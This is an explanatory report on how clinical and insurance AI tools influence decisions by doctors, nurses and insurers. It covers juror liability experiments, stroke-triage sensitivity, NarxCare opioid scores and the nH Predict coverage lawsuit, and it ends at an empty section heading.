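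Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), brought the results back into the news that November. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the case involved AI, what the AI had found and whether the jurors learned its error rate.

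| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Share siding with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. When the AI had found the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was involved, a difference Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim reports that jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to assume AI gets everything right until told otherwise.

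In March 2026, much the same team published a second experiment on the missed brain bleed, with 282 participants. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the two versions. In one, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Both radiologists wrongly concluded there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

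Reading the scan first without the AI therefore seems to protect radiologists legally, as well as letting them form their own opinion. But it takes an extra reading, and a department that has already filled the time the AI saved with more scans may not have time for one.

A little algebra shows how the penalty changes what a cautious doctor does. Suppose the AI flags a bleed that the doctor cannot see. Let *q* be the chance that the flag is right, *L* the doctor's expected loss from dismissing a bleed that is really there, and *k* the doctor's own cost of ordering another scan. A doctor who thinks only about personal risk orders the scan when

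*q* × *L* > *k*, or equivalently when *q* > *k* / *L*

If *L* rises in proportion to the jurors' verdicts, from 56 to 73, the threshold for *q* falls by about 23%. A doctor who would have ordered a scan at a 5% chance of a bleed would now order one at 3.8%. The shift is modest, but the threshold may already be very low, because the doctor bears little of the scan's expense or harm. Grayson Baird, who co-authored both experiments, told Penn State that patients bear the anxiety and further tests, and everyone pays higher healthcare costs. Bernstein worries about such defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

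The pressure mostly favours acting on the AI's flags. A doctor who suspects a bleed that the AI did not flag can still order another scan, and nothing in these experiments suggests a jury would object. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, jurors were, if anything, slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, so radiologists have a little less legal reason to search an unflagged scan carefully.

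An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), found a similar pattern for treatment decisions. It recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from 1,356; most of the others were excluded for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

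| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Gave the unusual dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI raised the average rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the doctor followed the AI. Legal scholars had warned that doctors would face more liability if they followed a computer's unusual advice. Participants blamed those doctors more than doctors who followed standard advice, but they blamed doctors who rejected the unusual advice even more. One reason may be hindsight, since participants could see that the AI's advice had been correct in the scenarios where the doctor rejected it.

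The ratings cover only cases where the patient came to harm. A doctor's overall legal risk also depends on how likely harm is:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

Rejecting the AI seems to raise the second term, but a doctor who is right to reject it lowers the first, possibly by much more. Alexander Stremitzer's advice in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reflects both effects. He suggests that physicians accept the recommendation when in doubt, but refuse it when they strongly believe it is wrong, because refusing could prevent harm. This is reasonable advice for an individual doctor, but if every doctor followed it, the tool would decide all the doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

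Mock juries are an imperfect guide to real ones. The participants read short written cases, and those in the chemotherapy experiment heard no competing experts. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues note that settlements depend partly on what the parties expect a jury to do. Lawsuits over AI are also still rare. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US reports seeing almost none. For now, the pressure to agree must come mainly from what doctors expect courts to do. The experiments tested jurors, so they did not measure how many doctors change their decisions because of that pressure.

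### Blame for following the tool

The same insurance executive warns that a physician who follows an AI recommendation away from standard care may also be in legal jeopardy. Phillips (2026) reports in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that Medical Protection, which protects doctors and other healthcare professionals, describes a double bind. A doctor who rejects good advice may face a negligence claim, and one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink", the obvious person to sue. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that, in surveys, the public consistently sees physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

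In the chemotherapy experiment, participants blamed doctors less for following wrong advice than for rejecting correct advice, so the two risks do not cancel out. A doctor who makes the same mistake as the tool can at least say that the software gave the same answer. But the radiology experiments covered only missed diagnoses, and a jury might be much harsher on a surgeon who operated because of a false alarm.

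In November 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. Legal protection for physicians would reduce the penalty for disagreeing with a tool, but it would also protect doctors who carelessly ignored good advice. It would not shorten patient lists or remove the extra work of refusing a recommendation.

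### Do doctors lose the skill to disagree?

A doctor must be able to do a task alone to notice when a tool has missed something, and a doctor who always uses the tool gets less practice working without it. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* study by Budzyń and colleagues on software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Four Polish centres began using it routinely in late 2021, according to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared adenoma detection rates in colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

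Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The link with AI exposure remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

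Other explanations are harder to rule out. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or detection may have been changing over time or with the seasons. Sánchez raises these objections and treats the result as an early signal from one country. The researchers who ran the study also stress the limits of an observational design, according to a media release on Scimex.

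Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to the software drawing a box around each polyp and searched less carefully without it. A reminder might fix that, while lost skill would require retraining, but the detection rate doesn't show which happened. Some specialists are more optimistic about the wider evidence. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal.

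The Polish result also covers only part of the skill a doctor needs to disagree with the software. Doctors must be able to find polyps the software misses, but they must also recognise when something it marks is harmless, which the detection rate does not measure.

### Pressures that came before AI

GMJ News' *AI in Medicine* (2026) reports the argument of one doctor, Frances Mei Hardin, that insurance mandates, administrative work and productivity measures were narrowing clinical judgement long before AI arrived. In her view, AI reflects these constraints rather than causing the loss of autonomy.

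Hardin's argument works best for staffing. The clinic that Giorgetti and colleagues describe could have doubled its patient lists without buying any software, and its doctors would have started cutting corners anyway. The argument works less well for liability, because a jury can compare a doctor's decision with the AI's only if there was an AI. The tool also changes what a hurried doctor is likely to do, because it supplies a specific answer for the patient, while a productivity target only pushes the doctor to finish sooner. The older pressures and the tool therefore probably reinforce each other, and removing the tool would leave doctors as rushed as before. A hospital could also use the time the tool saves to lengthen appointments, which would give doctors more chance to disagree with the tool.

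## Where has this been documented in patient care?

There is much less evidence from patient care than from the experiments. The FDA has warned that clinicians may be misusing stroke-detection software. Nurses have described alerts they felt bound to follow, and pain patients say they lost their medication because of a score. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often clinicians let an advisory tool decide. One reason is that this is hard to detect from a hospital's records, which contain the same order and signature whether or not the person who signed had thought about the case.

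### Stroke alerts

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries (a large vessel occlusion). Fast treatment saves brain tissue, so hospitals use software that checks CT scans for these blockages and alerts a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised one such product, Viz.ai's ContaCT, for notification only, according to a copy of the decision posted by the consultancy Innolitics. The specialist gets a message with a compressed preview of the scan and must open the full images on a diagnostic screen before making any decision about care. A radiologist still reads every scan, whether or not the software flagged it.

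The FDA reasoned that if the software missed a blockage, the radiologist would still find it at the usual time, and if it raised a false alarm, the specialist would lose a few minutes. A mistake by the software would therefore not harm the patient, provided that everyone behaved as the label assumed. The benefit could be large. In 44 cases where the software correctly detected a blockage, it notified the specialist after an average of 7 minutes, compared with 59 minutes under standard care.

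A specialist who gets used to such early messages may start to assume that no message means no blockage. In April 2022 the FDA sent healthcare providers a letter about this class of software, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), because information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know it was only for setting priorities. The FDA warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, injury and death. It also reminded doctors that some products don't check every artery in the brain.

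The FDA did not say how many clinicians had misunderstood the software, and it cited no cases of patient harm. It said it was working with manufacturers to inform users.

In July 2023 the FDA added a performance study to the letter. Kunst and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification*, tested two FDA-cleared products on consecutive emergency stroke scans, one product at each of two hospitals. Sensitivity, the share of real blockages that the software flags, depended heavily on which arteries they counted. Blockages were easiest to detect in the internal carotid artery, which carries blood up into the brain, and in M1, the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery. M2 is the next stretch, after the artery divides.

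| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity reported by the maker | 97% | 87.8% |
| Measured, internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Measured, with M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Measured, all the large arteries studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans with no result from the software | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

Hospital B's software did slightly better than its maker had reported, but only for blockages in the carotid artery or M1. Across all the large arteries Kunst and colleagues studied, both products missed about four in ten blockages. A separate study of Viz.ai's software, *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), found a similar pattern. The software detected 93% of blockages in M1 and 49% in M2.

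The software's design may explain part of this. The 2018 version of ContaCT measured how far the contrast dye extended along the large arteries and sent an alert if the filled stretch was shorter than 60 mm. A clot further along the artery leaves a longer stretch filled with dye, so the software can fail to send an alert even though the artery is blocked.

An unflagged scan is therefore not a negative scan. Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of scanned patients who have a blockage, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. Then

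chance of a blockage on an unflagged scan = *b* × (1 − *s*) / [*b* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*) × *t*]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blockage, and the software has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 92%. It leaves 868 scans unflagged, and 40 of those patients have a blockage. The absence of an alert therefore lowers a patient's chance of having one from 10% to 4.6%, or about one in 22. The result sounds much safer when a doctor describes it as 95% of unflagged scans being clear, but 90% would be clear even if the software never flagged anything, because 900 of the patients have no blockage.

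A specialist may also receive no message because the software produced no result, as happened with 11% of the scans at hospital A. The specialist might not be able to tell such a scan apart from one that the software analysed and did not flag.

Kunst and colleagues measured how well the software performed, not how clinicians used it. They took the original radiology report as the correct answer, so if a radiologist had missed a blockage because the software hadn't flagged the scan, the study would have counted that scan as a correct negative. Their method could therefore hide the problem the FDA had warned about. The study shows that it would be dangerous to assume an unflagged scan is clear, but not how often anyone does so.

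Viz.ai publishes the study's abstract on its website, including the less favorable figures. The study that found 49% detection in M2 still supports the software as a useful addition to stroke diagnosis, which fits its approved role.

Makers of this software must still go through FDA review before they can sell a new product. In December 2025 the agency sought comments on a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage tools, from this review under certain conditions (FDA, 2025). It rejected the petition in 2026 (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). The review covers the software and its labelling, but it can't control what a specialist concludes when the software sends no message.

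### Alerts that nurses felt bound to follow

An AI alert can look more like an order to a nurse, even though hospitals describe their alerts as support for staff. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) gives the example of Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago, an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

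Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

The alert came close to making the decision. Hart had examined the patient and had a good reason to depart from the protocol, but he seems to have lacked the authority to do so, and the treatment changed only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The software was only part of the cause, since it flagged a risk and the hospital's protocol then called for the treatment.

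This is one nurse's testimony about an event several years earlier, and the patient did not receive the fluids, so it does not show that the patient was harmed. Hart believed the doctor had averted a life-threatening complication. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case and called AI one of many tools that support its staff's judgement and do not replace it.

A hospital can also require nurses to respond to an alert without dictating the treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess the patient every time, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests its tools rigorously and monitors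 them continuously.

Mitchell's case is weaker evidence than Hart's that AI makes the decisions in practice, because the nurse still decides what the patient needs. One false alarm for every real one may be acceptable if the alerts help catch patients who are getting worse. But the alerts determine whom the nurse sees next. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each of 12 alerts in a shift and half are false, an hour goes to patients who didn't need the visit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the other patients during that hour, which Mitchell's estimate doesn't cover.

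BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, seems to have had too little influence to determine care at UC Davis Health, which introduced it in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, says its alerts were vague and often revealed no problem. Managers suggested it could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in this kind of stroke. The sensor didn't measure earlier signs such as slurred speech and difficulty waking the patient.

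UC Davis Health stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses were noticing the sickest patients' problems much faster than the sensor did. The hospital said, more mildly, that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors, which supports part of her account. The pilot shows that a hospital can compare a tool with its staff and existing equipment and then drop it.

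All three accounts come from nurses who chose to speak to a journalist, so they can't show how common these experiences are. Nurses may also have become warier after evaluations found Epic's widely used sepsis model much less accurate than marketed, although Epic disputes those findings. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, admits he first staffed his data-science team with doctors and no nurses. He now advises hospitals to ask nurses first and believe the nurse if a doctor disagrees.

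The dispute over AI has since become part of a larger one about staffing. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association told the City Council that private hospitals were spending on AI while their wards remained short of nurses. In January 2026, 15,000 nurses in the city were on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections. Understaffing leaves each nurse less time to question an alert, though the strike is not evidence that the tools make mistakes.

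### Opioid risk scores

Almost every US state keeps a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids and sedatives. NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, turns these records into scores for prescribers and pharmacists. The company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* describes three Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, which compare the patient with others in the same state. It also describes an Overdose Risk Score, which uses ten inputs from the database to compare the patient with people who died of an unintentional overdose.

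Narx Scores run from 000 to 999, but their digits don't form a single scale. The last digit is the number of current prescriptions, according to a Bamboo Health press release, and the first two come from factors such as the number of prescribers and the strength of the drugs. A score of 402 therefore means the patient has two current prescriptions, but a busy prescriber could easily read the whole number as a measure of danger.

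The Overdose Risk Score is even harder to interpret. Bamboo Health says the score, despite its name, does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose. About 90% of patients score below 400, so 650 looks alarming, but the company attaches no probability to that number. A prescriber has to guess how much risk a 650 represents, and nobody can check whether it is accurate as they could with a stated 5% risk.

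Bamboo Health also says that nobody should use the scores as the sole justification for giving or refusing medication. The warning is sensible but a weak safeguard. Suppose a doctor is unsure about ten patients and refuses opioids to the five with the highest scores. Each refusal also has other reasons behind it, such as a high dose or a history of depression, so the score is never the sole justification, even though the scores determined all ten decisions.

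In *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, KFF Health News reports Elizabeth Amirault's account of a hospital visit in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in August 2022. Amirault, who has chronic pain, was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement and said she was in severe pain. She recalls a nurse practitioner answering, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can’t give you any narcotics." If he meant this literally, he refused her narcotics based on the score alone.

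But we have only her account of the conversation. The nurse practitioner might have refused even without a score, after seeing the same prescriptions in the state database, or he might have had another reason and found it easier to cite the score. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar patients whose prescribers saw either the records alone or the records with scores.

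Other evidence makes her story more plausible without proving it. In the Medscape article *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025), Bobby Mukkamala, then president-elect of the American Medical Association, said many people give the score more emphasis than it deserves. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has warned that secret scoring formulas could produce biased results. It has also said that information from the prescription databases led some practices to dismiss patients, but that statement concerns the databases in general, not the scores specifically. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reported that it was unclear how much providers relied on NarxCare's scores.

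The Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit that has campaigned against NarxCare, told Axios that prescribers fear prosecution by the Drug Enforcement Administration if they give opioids to someone with a high score. Anson, in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, notes that even if a prescriber ignores the score, a pharmacy or insurer can still refuse to dispense or pay for the drug because of it.

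Refusing pain relief can do serious harm. KFF Health News cites research linking rapid dose changes to withdrawal, depression, anxiety and suicide, and patient advocates say some people turn to illegal drugs. This evidence doesn't measure how much harm the scores cause. Opioid prescribing has fallen by nearly half since 2012, but states, insurers and doctors all changed their practices in those years, so the fall can't be attributed to one product.

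There is also a reasonable case for the scores. Some patients collect opioids from several doctors who don't know about one another, and a prescriber who notices this could prevent a death. A 2021 study of nearly 1,500 patients in Ohio and Indiana called the scores a useful initial screening tool. Anson reports that they were 86.5% accurate at identifying patients at low risk of misuse. This supports using a low score as reassurance and a high one as a reason to look more closely, but not as grounds for refusing treatment. A tool can be good at recognising low-risk patients and still give many of them high scores.

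Critics argue that some patients get high scores for the wrong reasons. Kate Nicholson of the National Pain Advocacy Center says the score can count doctors in the same group practice as separate prescribers, and can penalise people who see several specialists for a complex illness. The law article *Dosing Discrimination* argues that such scores are probably inflated for groups including women and racial minorities with complex pain conditions. Bamboo Health replies that its analytics exclude race, ethnicity, insurance status and payment method. Excluding race doesn't fully answer the objection, because illness and access to care can affect how many doctors a patient sees.

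In May 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy asked the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device, warn its maker, Bamboo Health, and begin a mandatory recall. The company told Axios that the law exempts NarxCare because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps providers decide. The FDA's list of *CDRH Petitions* dates its response to 21 July. Inside Health Policy reported that the agency refused on procedural grounds, saying that a petition of this kind cannot trigger enforcement, but promised to investigate. The refusal therefore did not settle whether the scores were safe or whether the FDA had authority over NarxCare.

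The Doctor Patient Forum, a patients' group, tried again in 2025 with a petition for a formal review of whether NarxCare is a medical device and for rules that would make companies disclose their algorithms. The petition had drawn more than 1,000 comments by May of that year. In July 2026 Bamboo Health was still telling users not to rely on the scores alone. It also said that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers used NarxCare. Its clients can see the inputs and their weights, but patients cannot see their own scores in NarxCare. They can only request the underlying prescription records and ask the state to correct errors.

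The evidence that NarxCare decides who gets treated is mostly testimony, from doctors as well as patients. Their complaints are consistent enough to justify a proper study, but we can't estimate from them whether the scores determine one refusal in ten or one in a thousand.

### Language-model assistants

Hospitals also give clinicians language models that search patients' records and answer questions about them. The clinician is meant to decide what to do with the information. There is even less evidence about how clinicians use these answers in daily care than about how they use opioid scores.

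In 2025 Stanford Medicine introduced ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record. Scientific American reports one physician's account of how ChatEHR found a critical, hard-to-find detail in a cancer patient's records, after which a team that included six pathologists reached a definitive diagnosis. This is also testimony, but it favours the tool. The answer affected the patient's care without replacing the doctors' judgement, because they could check the detail in the record and several specialists considered what it meant.

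The same tool could effectively make a decision if a doctor asked it for a patient's current medicines and prescribed from the answer without opening the chart. Neither a count of queries nor a survey of whether doctors use an assistant would distinguish the two situations. The PreA chatbot trial could not distinguish them either, because it compared two groups of physicians and did not trace what each physician did with a particular answer.

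Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note raises a related problem. Many doctors like it because they no longer have to type while talking to the patient. In studies, it has saved anywhere from almost nothing to 22 minutes a day. A doctor who signs the draft unread saves the most time, but any mistake then enters the record, where the next doctor may take it for something a colleague observed.

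Mount Sinai in New York uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a heart procedure, give them instructions and answer their questions. Annapoorna Kini, who directs the unit, says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital for 37 years, told the City Council in November 2025 that nurses still had to check its work. The saving is about 40 hours a month, roughly one nurse's working week, and the time spent checking would reduce it unless Kini's figure already accounts for that time.

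## What happens when an insurer uses the tool?

A health insurer's decision about payment often determines whether treatment goes ahead. For example, an elderly woman who breaks her hip may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and rehabilitation. If her insurer stops paying on day 17, she can leave, appeal or pay for herself. At a hypothetical $400 a day, three more weeks would cost her $8,400. Her doctor may want her to stay, but many families can't find that much money at a few days' notice.

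An insurer can start using a prediction long before it refuses to pay. When the patient arrives, software estimates how long she will stay. The insurer's staff use the estimate to plan her discharge and choose a date to review her case, and at the review someone decides whether she still qualifies for coverage. The software has no formal authority over payment, but its estimate can become the decision if staff have little freedom to depart from it.

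### nH Predict

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave the hospital on behalf of insurers. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered by a former Cigna executive who is critical of insurers. In July 2019 naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. In 2020 a subsidiary of UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth.

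The news outlet STAT exposed the algorithm's role in November 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered, retelling the story, says internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. STAT also reported that the margin had earlier been 3%.

For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Staff had practically no room to depart from the estimate if the target applied to each patient, and a little if it applied to a whole caseload. If a coordinator has 20 patients with projected stays of 17 days each, the total is 340 days, so the margin is 3.4 days. If one patient needs 40 days, 23 more than projected, the other 19 would have to leave about 20 days early between them to meet the target. Either version would pressure staff much as managers' tracking of overrides does in a hospital.

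UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, relying on declarations by two witnesses, Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler. They say about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict. They also say the tool helps coordinators arrange services such as home care and choose dates for reviewing a stay, though coordinators make the final decision on the dates.

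Even on that account, the tool can affect when coverage is reviewed. This can do harm if physicians sometimes decide wrongly. Suppose each review wrongly ends coverage for 10% of the patients who still need care. A patient who needs 40 days of care and has reviews on days 17, 24, 31 and 38 then has a 34% chance of losing coverage too early, compared with 10% if the only review is on day 31. The tool could therefore lead a physician to make more wrong denials even if the physician never looks at its estimate.

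| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's account | Court's position so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nH Predict decide coverage? | Staff must follow its recommendations | Only physicians deny care, without relying on it | Undecided |
| Do staff face discipline for departing from it? | Yes, including dismissal | UnitedHealth denies this | Undecided, but UnitedHealth must produce records for staff who recommend care |
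| Does it affect the timing of reviews? | It leads to early denials | It helps coordinators choose review dates | Undecided |

### What the denial figures show

In October 2024, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on Medicare Advantage insurers and care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to report figures quoted in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). The subcommittee also reported a ninefold rise for skilled nursing facilities, where naviHealth uses the tool.

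The rise fits the allegation that nH Predict caused more denials, but naviHealth started managing the care at about the same time. Comparing the years before and after can't separate the software's effect from the effects of new reviewers or policy changes. Researchers would need to compare similar patients under the same reviewers, with and without the estimate.

The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is weaker evidence. It comes from the lawsuit's allegation that patients won about 90% of appeals, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials might include many mistakes or few, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial after receiving documents that the first reviewer didn't have.

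High reversal rates are also common across the industry. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. That means insurers reversed at least 300,000 denials, or nearly a tenth of the total. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appeals over skilled-nursing stays succeeded, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth processed. The small difference gives little reason to blame nH Predict in particular, but the high reversal rates cast doubt on the original denials.

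### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that his records show the fractures, that his side appealed, and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies that the nH Predict tool dictated coverage.

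Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The case could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, published that month. The plaintiffs allege that most of the named patients lost coverage after roughly 8 to 19 days, and that one of them, William Hull, received no coverage for care after hospital.

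In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining dispute is whether the company kept that promise. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) also traces the dispute to this promise. UnitedHealth could therefore win or lose regardless of how accurate nH Predict's estimates were.

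UnitedHealth asked the US District Court for the District of Minnesota to start with evidence on whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians. The court's *Order* (2025) refused to divide the process this way. In March 2026, the court's *Order* (2026) required the company to produce documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of its AI review board's oversight and of the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. It does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data.

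The ruling described in ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* settles only what evidence the plaintiffs can see, although the article calls it a sign that such lawsuits are gaining traction. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It cited the Senate report's finding that denials had more than doubled, but only to explain why older documents were relevant.

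The plaintiffs may be able to test their main allegation without the source code, by comparing each patient's predicted discharge date with the date coverage ended and the clinical notes from that week. If coverage ended near the predicted date even for patients whose notes showed they weren't ready for discharge, the estimate probably played a large part in the decision. Matching dates alone wouldn't prove this, because an accurate tool would often predict the right date.

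The plaintiffs want compensation partly for overpaying for plans that they say lacked the promised review by clinicians (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. In its latest rulings, the court allowed UnitedHealth to raise this defense on 1 September 2026 and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on 4 September.

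In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set the end of 2026 as the deadline for asking to certify the class and December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Both dates may move because the court has since asked the parties to propose extensions. As of early September 2026, the court had not certified a class or decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement.

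### Why an accurate average is a bad limit

Even an accurate estimate can harm patients if an insurer treats the average stay as a maximum. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for each of ten similar patients, who need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 20, 30 and 40 days. Their average stay is exactly 17 days.

If the insurer stops paying after 17 days, seven patients get all the care they need. The other three lose 3, 13 and 23 days, or 39 days in total. The average was right only because the seven shorter stays fell a total of 39 days below it, which offset the three longer ones. The insurer keeps the savings from the shorter stays without paying for any days past 17.

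In general, if *N* is the number of days a patient needs and *m* is the average, then

average covered stay = *m* − average of max(*N* − *m*, 0)

The last term is the average number of days lost, counting zero for patients who leave before the limit. It is above zero whenever patients' needs differ. In this example it is 3.9 days, so the average covered stay falls to 13.1 days.

The original estimate is also out of date by day 17. Seven of the ten patients have recovered by then, and the remaining three need an average of 30 days in total. The best estimate for a patient who still needs care on day 17 is therefore another 13 days, but a coordinator who relies on the original estimate would expect the patient to leave that day.

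If the insurer then updated the tool using only covered stays, the new estimate would be 13.1 days. Using that estimate as a limit would reduce the average covered stay to about 11.6 days, although the patients' needs hadn't changed. This risk is hypothetical, and nothing in the Lokken filings shows that naviHealth updates nH Predict this way.

A better tool could give different predictions to the patients who need 8 and 40 days. That would reduce the harm, but some patients would still need longer than the tool predicted.

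Insurers have reasonable grounds for using such estimates. A facility that earns more from longer stays may keep patients who could safely go home, so an unexpectedly long stay is worth checking. UnitedHealth also points out that Congress wanted private Medicare plans to help contain costs. An insurer can examine the patient again on day 17 without making it the last day of coverage.

### Cigna's one-second reviews

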